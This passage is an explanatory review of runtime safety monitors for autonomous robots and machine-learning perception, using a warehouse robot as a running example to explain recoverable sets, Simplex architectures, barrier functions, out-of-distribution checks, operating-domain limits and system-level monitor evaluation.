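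On the Sterela robot, the default requirement excluded the obvious rule for prohibited zones, stopping completely when the robot came too close, because the robot could not move away again after such a stop. Masson switched to the weaker requirement and accepted that a person would have to move the robot and restart it.

The runway lamps caused more trouble because the robot's sensor arm has to pass 15 to 20 centimetres above them. A rule that stopped the robot near any obstacle would have prevented its work. The engineers added a lidar on the arm to separate low obstacles from tall ones, and a second safe response that prevented the robot from turning towards the lamps. SMOF found a suitable set of rules for a simplified model with a single obstacle. A more realistic model had 94 warning states instead of 16, and SMOF could not search it in a reasonable time. A faster search finished in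 four minutes without finding a solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive.

In another case, a Kuka robot had to avoid tilting an open box too far. Its monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. One solution was to enforce the rule only outside the storage area, because parts dropped inside it would not fall far. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which preserved the original requirement but required engineers to build a reliable lock.

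According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, when SMOF finds no solution, the cause is often this demanding default requirement. Masson therefore extended the tool so that engineers can specify which functions the robot must keep. Even so, permissiveness is only a minimum test of usefulness. A robot that crawls through every aisle would pass, because the test checks whether the robot can reach a state, not how long it takes.

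The last check is for conflicts between rules. A car could have one rule to brake when the vehicle in front is close and another to accelerate when the vehicle behind is close. In heavy traffic, it could not obey both. Masson combined the models for the Sterela robot's four invariants, and the model checker found no conflict.

The resulting proof holds if the model includes every relevant transition between states, the sensors report the right state and each safe response works as modelled. *Safe-ROS* (2025) has a similar limitation. It presents an architecture with a formally verified safety function that can monitor a robot and intervene, but it does not prove that the robot and the function are safe together. A full safety argument would also have to cover safe states, recovery procedures and tolerance of faults.

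### Safe states and recoverable states

The warehouse robot's safe set contains every state in which it is not in a collision, so a monitor that braked only at the edge of this set would brake at the moment of impact. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the states from which braking can still prevent a collision. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with a pallet one metre ahead is in the safe set but already outside the recoverable set, because even if the monitor reacts immediately, the robot will hit the pallet at about 1.1 metres per second.

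Phan and colleagues pair a neural network with a trusted baseline controller. They define the recoverable set as a set of states that contains no unsafe state and in which the baseline controller's next command always leads to another state in the set. If the baseline takes over inside the set, the system therefore stays safe at every later step.

Phan and colleagues give several ways to check whether the network's next command could take the system out of this set. Engineers can shrink the set by the largest possible change in one time step and switch whenever the system leaves the smaller set. The monitor can also simulate one step ahead or, if the outcome is uncertain, calculate every state the system might reach. With a control cycle of 50 milliseconds, the warehouse robot moves 7.5 centimetres per cycle. Its limit for stationary obstacles should therefore be 1.65 metres, unless the 0.3-second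 delay already includes the wait for the next check.

A recoverable set is defined for a particular safe response under particular conditions. The set shrinks when the brakes wear or the floor gets wet, even if the software hasn't changed, so a monitor that still uses the old limit will act too late.

Some designs switch to the backup controller later. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a robot that keeps learning while it works, with a conventional controller as a backup. The robot must always stay within a defined safety set, but the design switches to the backup only once the robot has left that set. This can prevent harm if the set's limits include a margin, such as a speed cap well below the dangerous value. If the edge of the set were a collision, the backup would start too late.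 Cai, Mao and Lebiere tested the design on a four-legged robot in a real forest and on a simulated off-road vehicle.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it did so as soon as the robot re-entered the recoverable set, the robot might brake and accelerate repeatedly in front of the same pallet. Phan and colleagues either require the robot to be some distance from the switching boundary or simulate the network for several steps to check that it would not trigger another switch.

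While the baseline is in control, their system also retrains the network, penalising commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. To test this on a simulated inverted pendulum, they used two training algorithms. With each, they trained one controller with penalties and another by replacing each bad command with the baseline's command. Over 1,000 random starting states, the controllers trained with replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties produced none. Learning only from corrected commands apparently did not teach the network what to avoid. Better training reduces interventions, but the safety guarantee still comes from the monitor and the baseline.

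### Checking the backup plan while the robot drives

In these designs, engineers have to prove before deployment that the baseline controller is safe. This is easy if the controller only applies the brakes, but difficult if it has to steer several robots around one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its baseline controller can be another neural network and can make mistakes, because the monitor checks each plan before relying on it.

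On every cycle, the main controller proposes a command. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state the robot can safely hold indefinitely, such as standing still. The monitor predicts where the plan would take the robot. If the whole plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it continues with the plan it stored on the previous cycle.

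Suppose the warehouse robot is 1.3 metres from a pallet and moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds and, for simplicity, no reaction delay. The policy commands the robot to keep driving. The backup plan is to drive for one cycle, which takes 0.15 metres, and then brake, which takes 1.125 metres. The total of 1.275 metres is less than the distance to the pallet, so the monitor accepts the plan and stores it. One cycle later, the pallet is 1.15 metres away and the policy gives the same command. The new plan would also need 1.275 metres, so the monitor rejects it and follows the rest of the stored plan. The robot brakes and stops 2.5 centimetres from the pallet.

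Mehmood and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the system safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. The second condition requires the monitor to have an accurate model of how the robot moves and what can disturb it. If the robot brakes less well than the model predicts, a plan that passed the check can still end in a collision. The monitor also has to finish its calculation in time, but if it is late, it only falls back on the stored plan.

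A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts that plan. In one of their simulations, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control. With the monitor, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

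### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function lets the monitor change the policy's command only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the permitted set and zero at its edge. The monitor then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge, it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the policy's command breaks this condition, the monitor substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

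Suppose the warehouse robot should stay at least one metre from a stationary pallet, so h = d − 1, where d is the distance in metres. If the robot drives straight towards the pallet, h falls at the robot's speed v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 1). With γ = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at 1.5 metres per second from 4 metres away, 1.0 from 3 metres and 0.5 from 2 metres. Its deceleration never exceeds 0.75 metres per second squared, which is within its braking ability. With γ = 1, the rule would require 1.5 metres per second squared, and the guarantee would fail because the loaded robot cannot brake that hard.

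The rule also works only if some allowed command satisfies it. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, h falls at 1.6 metres per second even when the robot stands still. Once the person and robot are less than 4.2 metres apart, stopping no longer satisfies the condition, and the robot would have to reverse. The calculation also leaves out the reaction delay and assumes the distance measurement is correct. Manganaris and colleagues mention research in which a learning algorithm produces the barrier function. Engineers must then also verify that the learned function meets the condition throughout the permitted set.

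### Measuring how close the robot came to the limit

In signal temporal logic, the margin by which a robot satisfied or broke a rule is its robustness value, which is positive for a satisfied rule and negative for a broken one. For the rule

□ ( d ≥ 1.575 )

which requires the clearance d always to be at least 1.575 metres, the value is the smallest difference between the measured clearance and the limit. Suppose the robot measures clearances of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.5 metres. The differences are 0.825, 0.425 and −0.075 metres. The robustness value is −0.075 metres, so the robot violated the rule, although it did not necessarily hit anything.

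The violation might not even have been dangerous. The limit of 1.575 metres applies at 1.5 metres per second. If the robot had already slowed to 1.1 metres per second by the third measurement, it needed only 0.935 metres to stop and had 0.565 metres to spare. Its smallest margin was then the 0.425 metres at the second measurement. A better rule compares the clearance with the stopping distance at the current speed:

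□ ( d − 0.3v − v²/2 ≥ 0 )

The robustness value covers only the moments when the robot took measurements, and it is only as accurate as those measurements. The clearance could have been smaller between two lidar scans. If the lidar reads 0.1 metres too far, a reported margin of 0.05 metres is actually a violation of 0.05 metres. When a rule combines several conditions, the robustness value is that of the worst one, so engineers have to convert distances and speeds to a common scale.

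### Estimating risk when part of the scene is hidden

All these calculations depend on the monitor having the relevant state, and part of that state is missing when a worker is behind a shelf. Phan and colleagues note that a system can often reconstruct the missing parts from past states and actions, but that doing so is error-prone.

A monitor can instead estimate the probability of a violation in the near future. One tool for this is a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states that the monitor cannot observe directly. The model gives the probability of moving between states and the probability of each observation in each state. From a sequence of observations, the monitor calculates the probability that the system will violate a safety rule within a set number of steps and raises an alarm if this probability exceeds a threshold.

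The probabilities usually come from data, which is scarce for rare events. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues therefore give each transition a range of probabilities. The monitor reports the highest risk these ranges allow. Suppose workers stepped out from behind a particular shelf in 2 of 40 recorded passes. An ordinary model would put the probability at 5%, while a model with ranges might allow anything from 1% to 15%. If the alarm threshold is 10%, only the second model makes the robot slow down. With more recordings, the range narrows and needless alarms become rarer.

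Skurka and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on those of an ideal monitor as the number of samples grows without limit. The ideal monitor makes the best possible estimate from the available observations, so it can still be wrong about what is behind the shelf. The proof also requires the model to contain the right states, because more data will not add a missing state such as "worker behind the shelf".

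They tested the method on simulated problems, including an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway and a robot observing another robot's position. In one version of the two-robot problem, monitors with ordinary hidden Markov models underestimated the risk in almost half of the observation sequences. Monitors with ranges almost always overestimated it, as intended. On the smaller problems, the monitors with ranges also followed the ideal monitor more closely than two methods that learned to predict risk directly from observations. Their false-alarm rates were only modestly higher than the ideal monitor's. The clearest exception was a version of the game snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the state variables and the monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk, though less often than the ordinary model.

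On a larger problem, with 10,760 states, every method produced estimates far from the ideal, and a run with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Speed may also matter. On one two-robot problem, a monitor with ranges took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model. But Skurka and colleagues had not tried to optimise this, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels only 3 centimetres in 20 milliseconds.

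Such an estimate could justify slowing the warehouse robot before a blind corner. It could not safely replace the stopping-distance check, because the robot needs just as much distance to stop for a worker it was unlikely to meet.

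## Checking what a perception component sees and reports

If a stopping-distance check gets its distances from the warehouse robot's learned person detector, a monitor has to check the detector too. Researchers have proposed many monitors for this purpose. These monitors do different jobs, although researchers often discuss them as if they all did the same one.

### Three questions about one image

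*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors by what they test. An operating-domain monitor tests whether the robot is working in the conditions its developers designed it for. An out-of-distribution monitor tests whether an input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor is meant to detect the inputs that the network gets wrong. Three situations in the warehouse show how the results of these tests can differ.

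| Situation | Inside the operating domain? | Like the training data? | Output correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives at 3 metres per second, although its developers tested it only up to 2. The detector finds a worker in an ordinary image. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A worker in a lit aisle wears a bright orange suit that appears in no training image. The detector finds them. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A worker in everyday clothes walks down a lit aisle. The detector misses them. | Yes | Yes | No |

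A monitor that checks only the image cannot detect the excessive speed. An out-of-distribution monitor would raise a false alarm and stop the robot because of the orange suit, but would accept the image in which the detector missed someone.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows the same mismatch with small photographs of animals and vehicles. The paper's network classified 93.7% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at twice the original brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. The network still recognised one of the cats at four times the brightness, and it misclassified a frog in an unaltered picture.

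It is unclear at which of these brightness levels the pictures stop resembling the training data. If engineers set the limit at a factor of two, the monitor rejects a set of pictures even though the network reads four in five of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training images are unambiguously familiar. Even these are not always safe to accept. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a trained network often misclassifies some of its own training images.

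Whether an output is correct has a clearer definition. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where x is an input, f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The set belongs to one particular network, so retraining the person detector can change it even if the training images stay the same.

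Nobody can calculate Ω(x) while the robot is working, so monitors use substitutes such as how familiar the input is. According to Guérin and colleagues, developers use much the same methods to detect unfamiliar inputs as to detect wrong outputs, but they test them differently.

### From a box around the data to the network's internals

The simplest method stores the minimum and maximum of each feature in the training data, where a feature is any measured property of the input. The monitor rejects an input if any feature lies outside its range.

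Suppose engineers describe each camera image by two numbers from 0 to 100, its average brightness and its graininess. The day-shift training images have a brightness of 60 to 90 and a graininess of 5 to 15. The night-shift images have a brightness of 10 to 30 and a graininess of 40 to 70, because the camera amplifies the weak light. The stored ranges are therefore 10 to 90 for brightness and 5 to 70 for graininess. They form a box with an area of 80 × 65 = 5,200, but the two groups of images occupy 300 + 600 = 900 of it, so about 83% of the box contains no training images.

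A failing camera might produce an image with a brightness of 80 and a graininess of 60. The monitor accepts this image because each value is within its range, although no image in the training data resembles it. The monitor also rejects an image with a brightness of 92 and a graininess of 10, although it is almost identical to many daytime images.

Widening the box by five units on every side would solve the second problem but make the first one worse. The number five is also hard to justify. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that a short distance in one dimension can matter much more than a long one in another. For example, five units of graininess might hide a distant person from the detector even if five units of brightness make no difference to it. And if engineers widen the box after every needless stop, it can grow without limit. The Club mentions storing the locations of large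 empty regions as well, which is easy with two features but harder with the 3,072 values in a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels.

**Distance to the nearest training sample** works better on both images. The failing camera's image is at least 45 units from any training image, and the slightly bright one is only about 2 units away, so a monitor with a threshold of 10 correctly rejects the first and accepts the second. But the result depends on the units. If the engineers had recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the bright image would be about 20 units away and the monitor would reject it. The Club suggests choosing the threshold by expert judgement or from the typical distances between neighbouring samples in the data. Conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses held-out data, is another option.

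The Club also suggests replacing an unfamiliar input with the closest familiar one. This might be reasonable for a temperature reading, but if the person detector receives an image of a worker in an orange suit, the closest familiar image could be of an empty aisle.

**Ensembles** don't require a definition of distance. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If five detectors give scores of 90%, 85%, 20%, 75% and 10% for the same person, the monitor should not rely on any one of them. Running five networks takes more computing power than running one, and they can still make the same mistake.

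**Checks on internal activations** examine how the network arrived at its output. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training data through the trained network again and store the patterns of active neurons. During operation, the monitor compares the current pattern with the stored ones and warns if it differs from all of them in more than a permitted number of neurons. If the only stored pattern is 110100, then 110110 differs in one neuron and 001011 in all six. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted the permitted number, the monitor flagged a significant share of the misclassifications on a test set, with few false alarms.

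This kind of check may also catch some hardware faults. The Club describes a method designed to detect randomly flipped bits in memory by looking for anomalies in a network's intermediate values. In some image networks, such faults tend to push the output towards a small number of classes, so the robot could repeat the calculation whenever one of those classes appears.

A pattern can be unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) therefore proposes a narrower test. The last part of the landing network turns its internal representation of the scene into numbers, and analysis shows which internal features this part relies on. The monitor discards the prediction if those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency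 (EASA) lists inputs, outputs and this internal representation as targets for monitoring, but established methods exist only for inputs and outputs.

The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", but Guérin and colleagues use the term differently. A network can give the right answer without the expected features, or a wrong answer with them. The test also suits a network that always returns a number better than it suits the person detector, because when the detector misses someone, it returns no prediction for that person that the monitor could discard.

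### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can also compare the detector's outputs with one another. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that checks for objects of abnormal size or in abnormal places, labels that change from one image to the next, and objects that suddenly disappear.

A second sensor makes the size check more precise. If the warehouse camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 4 metres away should be 600 × 1.7 / 4 = 255 pixels high in the image. If the detector reports a person 60 pixels high and the lidar measures 4 metres to the same spot, the object is 40 centimetres tall, so it is probably not someone standing up. It could still be a worker who has collapsed, so the robot should slow down rather than discard the detection.

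Rules of this kind need outputs with a clear meaning, such as a label or a height. Many newer robots instead pass embeddings between their components. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network has learned to use to represent a scene. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a way to write rules about what happens over time directly in terms of embeddings. This avoids a separate module for recognising objects, which could make its own errors. But two scenes can have similar embeddings even when they differ in a way that matters for the rule. For example, an aisle might have almost the same embedding with or without a person in it.

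The best response to an alarm depends on its cause, whichever method raised it. Ferreira and colleagues note that removing noise or switching to a backup sensor can help with a faulty camera or fog. Neither helps when people wear unfamiliar clothes. If an object belongs to none of the network's categories, the response should not depend on getting a better output from the network. For the warehouse robot, slowing down or stopping is suitable in all these cases, though it will cause needless delays in some.

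### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

Engineers can usually name the quantities that operating-domain monitors use, such as speed, light level or rainfall, but measuring them in time can be difficult. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to document how the system detects the edge of its domain and to show that it does so in operation.

When no sensor measures the relevant condition, the system has to use a proxy. In one example, a self-driving car is allowed to drive only in rain up to a certain intensity. The car has no instrument to measure that intensity, but its automatic wipers have a rain sensor. The wipers switch to their rapid setting at an intensity below the permitted maximum, so the car can treat that switch as the limit of its operating domain.

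In the same example, the car reacts before it reaches the real limit, which leaves a margin. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres per hour with gusts of up to 20, but its software uses a single, simpler limit of 12 kilometres per hour. The margin has to cover sensor noise, ageing and the delay before a reading arrives.

Developers must consider at least four cases: approaching the edge of the domain from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the domain. For each case, they ask whether the system could recognise the edge too early or too late, report it wrongly or not at all, or keep an old verdict for too long or too short a time. They must mitigate any combination of case and error that could be hazardous. Tests can only sample a complicated edge, so developers may also need simulation and analysis.

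Suppose the warehouse robot's developers have shown that it is safe at light levels above 100 lux. If the monitor used exactly that value, a flickering lamp could make the robot stop and start several times a minute. The robot could instead leave autonomous mode when the light falls below 120 lux and return only after the light has stayed above 150 lux for ten seconds. This lag, called hysteresis, favours staying outside the domain, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

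These checks only work if engineers know which conditions a component can handle. For a learned component they often don't, because its accuracy may depend on conditions that nobody thought to list.

### VerifAI: learning the limits from simulated taxiing

VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that searches for such conditions in simulation. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used it on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for aircraft taxiing along a runway. TaxiNet's neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing, and a controller steers according to this estimate. Torfah and colleagues had no information about the network's training images.

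A short program described the possible conditions. The time of day varied from 6 am to 6 pm, it rained in a third of the runs, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The requirement applied to the whole aircraft, which had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later. The 5-step gap gave the monitor time to act before the aircraft strayed. They used this data to train a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions. They weighted the training to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed violations.

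The first monitor used only the weather, time of day and starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and confused the network. Alarms were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues then trained a second monitor that also used information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. It switched to the backup controller on the long stretch of skid marks and returned control to the network afterwards.

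The first monitor failed because it had no data on skid marks, and more simulations with the same inputs would not have helped. A real aircraft would also need a reliable source for that data, such as a runway map, since a second camera network could have the same weakness as TaxiNet.

Torfah and colleagues show example runs but do not give rates of false alarms or missed violations. Their backup was a simple controller that stood in for a human pilot, and a real person may need much longer to take over. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which a driver needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car, so a monitor that relies on a human would have to predict trouble much earlier.

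### SYSAI and R2U2: 28 rules for a runway

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) is an extended account of NASA researchers' work on a similar centreline-tracking system. The work combines two tools, SYSAI and R2U2. Before deployment, SYSAI runs simulations and builds a statistical model of where the system is safe. It chooses most test cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, which saves time because each run takes about three minutes. During operation, R2U2 checks rules, many of which use limits taken from SYSAI's results.

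The system has 28 rules, which cover the aircraft, the neural network, the camera and the surroundings. Some check consistency, for example that the network's estimates neither jump around nor stay frozen for long. Others concern the operating domain. The training images all came from 9 am. SYSAI showed that, as a result, darker images from earlier in the morning reduced performance and the aircraft's shadow made the system fail in the afternoon. One rule therefore allows operation only between 9 am and 2.30 pm.

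This rule is easy to check and explain, but it uses the time of day as a proxy for the shadow. On an overcast afternoon, it stops a system that might work well, whereas the decision tree from VerifAI would often let it continue. The rule may also be slightly too permissive on a sunny day, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 pm.

The R2U2 monitor can also choose between two neural networks. One performs better overall but is sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the camera lens. The other is less accurate but less affected by dirt. When dirt appears in a critical area, R2U2 switches to the second network, and if neither is suitable, it switches to a trusted fallback. Another rule limits how often it may switch. Most rules allow short violations to avoid too many false alarms.

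Several rules depend on the output they are supposed to check. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right-hand edge of the runway and has been pointing further right for ten seconds. The aircraft's position and heading both come from the neural network, so the rule can miss an error in either. The design includes a navigation system such as GPS, but He and Schumann don't treat its measurements as verified. They tested the design only in simulation and report no alarm rates.

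### Training a monitor on degraded speed signs

For both runway systems, engineers used conditions that they could name and measure separately. Engineers can also train a monitor to assess the quality of the image itself. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) at the University of York did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs.

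They started with 4,110 photographs of German signs, on which the network had an accuracy of 98%. They then added haze and blur, each at five levels including zero. For haze, they mixed every pixel with a fixed colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel value, C is the haze colour and ε is the strength. With ε = 0.4, a dark pixel of value 50 under white haze of value 255 becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 255 = 132, so a black digit turns grey. The 25 combinations of haze and blur produced 102,750 images.

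Vardal and colleagues measured the network's accuracy for each combination and sorted the combinations into three bands. Above 70%, the car could drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it would limit its speed to gain time for more images. Below 40%, it would hand over to a person or stop. Fifteen combinations fell in the top band, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. A second neural network learned to predict the band from a single image and was right for 92% of the test images.

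For comparison, a monitor that always output "drive normally" would be right 60% of the time, because 15 of the 25 combinations are in the top band. The test images may have been easier than new ones. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph probably ended up in both.

More importantly, the 92% measures how often the monitor's output matches a label for the network's average accuracy at a given level of haze and blur, not how often the monitor catches a misread sign. In the top band, the network could misread up to 30% of signs, and the monitor would still count as correct if it output "drive normally" for every one of them. The monitor is better understood as a visibility gauge calibrated to one network.

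Vardal and colleagues present the work as a first demonstration. Real fog is not uniform across an image, and a moving car's camera captures each sign several times. They suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk images before giving a warning, which would reduce false alarms but add a delay.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The York monitor is itself a neural network, so engineers cannot easily inspect why it gives a particular output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that instead learns fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, such as "if the scene is fairly dark and the person is rather far away, do not trust the detector". Engineers can review the rules before deployment to decide where the car may drive, and the car can then use the same rules as a runtime monitor. The monitor still makes mistakes, but a person can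 find the reason by reading its rules.

In the same year, *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, set out a process for deciding where monitors are needed. Engineers trace the data through the system, identify the points where an error could break a requirement, and add a monitor at each one. In the warehouse robot, this could mean checking both the camera image and the list of people that the detector passes on. The paper relies on earlier studies for evidence that the individual monitors work.

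Dario and colleagues then combined the three types of monitor. They count an input outside the operating domain only as a domain violation, and reserve "out-of-distribution" for unfamiliar inputs inside the domain, so that no case is counted under two monitors. For a warehouse robot approved for lit aisles, an image taken during a power cut is a domain violation, while the orange suit is an out-of-distribution input. They tested the scheme on runway detection during landing and concluded that the types complement one another. They also note that most out-of-distribution methods were made for classifying whole images, and that few exist for detecting objects within them, as the warehouse detector does.

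### Scoring a monitor by its effect on the whole system

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting every input, so a useful score has to count the monitor's drawbacks as well as what it prevents.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures:

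- Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes, compared with the same system without it.
- Residual hazard is the amount that remains, compared with a system whose perception is always right.
- Availability cost is the loss of useful service due to the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the network causes on its own.

These measures can give a different result from detection accuracy, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar, meaning unlike the training data. The warehouse detector gets 50 images wrong, 30 of them unfamiliar and 20 familiar. Only ten of these errors would lead to a collision, four on unfamiliar images and six on familiar ones. Monitor A recognises unfamiliar images perfectly. Monitor B is poor at this, but its developers tuned it to catch cases where the detector misses a person close to the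 robot.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images rejected | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Safety gain (collisions prevented) | 4 | 9 |
| Residual hazard (collisions remaining) | 6 | 1 |
| Availability cost (correct outputs rejected) | 70 | 35 |

Monitor A has a perfect score for out-of-distribution detection and catches more errors, but Monitor B prevents more than twice as many collisions and rejects half as many correct outputs. The table assumes that the robot responds in time to every rejection.

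Guérin and colleagues tested how much of this problem arises with real data. They ran six monitors with two types of network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including new categories, altered images and deliberate attacks. They found that very good out-of-distribution scores can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by these scores does not identify the best one for catching errors. Monitors also improved when their training data excluded images that the network had misclassified. Otherwise, a monitor learns to accept inputs on which the network is known to fail.

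Many developers still test monitors on synthetic unfamiliar data, partly because it is easy. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to check whether a monitor recognises artificially altered inputs as unfamiliar. This check is a reasonable way to find bugs in the monitor, but Monitor A would pass it perfectly, so it cannot show that the robot has become safer.

System-level scores also have limits. To compute them, engineers need images with known correct answers and must decide how serious each error would be. The images must also represent what the robot will meet, which is hardest to ensure for the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor is supposed to catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure how often a detector of out-of-scope use raises a false alarm on normal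 data, but not what share of all out-of-scope cases it catches, because nobody has a representative sample of those cases.

A simple operating-domain check can be easier to quantify. In an example from the same paper, a component is approved only for use in Germany, and half of all out-of-scope use is driving abroad. If a location check detects 99% of those cases, it catches at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope use. The estimate of one half still comes from data and expert opinion, and an error in it causes a proportional error in the result.

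## Checking learned policies and language-directed plans

Suppose the warehouse fits its robot with an arm to shelve bottles of cleaning products. A worker tells the robot to put the bleach away. The robot drives slowly, keeps enough room to stop, grips the bottle gently and sets it down next to an acidic descaler. If both bottles leak, the mixture will give off chlorine gas. The lidar monitor correctly raises no alarm, because it only compares distances with speeds. A monitor on the person detector would not help either, because the detector finds everyone in the aisle.

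To catch this mistake, a monitor needs constraints on the task itself, such as which object goes where, in what order, and whether the robot is making progress. Engineers can write these constraints as rules and turn them into executable checks. They can also train a monitor on many recorded runs of the robot to recognise when a run is going wrong.

The choice depends partly on how the robot turns an instruction into movement. In some robots, a language model (a neural network that produces text) writes a plan of named actions, such as "go to shelf 4" or "place the bottle", and other software carries them out. A rule can refer to those names. Other robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements as a series of numbers. Because these numbers don't name actions, a monitor has to work out what the robot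 is doing before it can apply a rule about storing bleach.

### Translating a laboratory rule into a monitor

Laboratories have plenty of written safety rules, but a robot's controller cannot use the sentences directly. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, present a system that translates them into monitors. One rule, which concerns hydrochloric acid, reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in bleach. A language model converts the sentence into six fields:

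| Field | Value for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

A conventional program then builds the monitor. It uses the type of constraint to select a check that programmers wrote in advance, and it looks up the substances in a registry of known chemicals and their incompatibilities. It rejects the translation if a field is invalid or no suitable check exists.

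Suppose the robot's policy now proposes to pour acid into a beaker. The rule covers pouring, so the monitor looks up what the beaker contains, finds sodium hypochlorite and blocks the action, without using the language model. The rule also covers transferring and mixing, but not storing two closed bottles side by side, so it would not have prevented the mistake in the warehouse.

To train the translator, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, chemical references and experts, and reworded them to get 812 examples. They then tested it on rules from kinds of source absent from its training data. It identified the actions a rule covers fairly well, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous actions. But it reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of the rules. Some mismatches may be harmless, because "temp > 80"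 and "80 < temp" mean the same thing.

Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% of episodes in simulation. Both robots had monitors. The 39.5% is for rules translated by the language model before it was trained for the task, and the 23.8% is for rules translated by the finished translator. A translator that used only simple text patterns reached 34.2%, better than the language model before that training. The safety layer also logged the unsafe events, so a hazard that no monitor covered could go uncounted.

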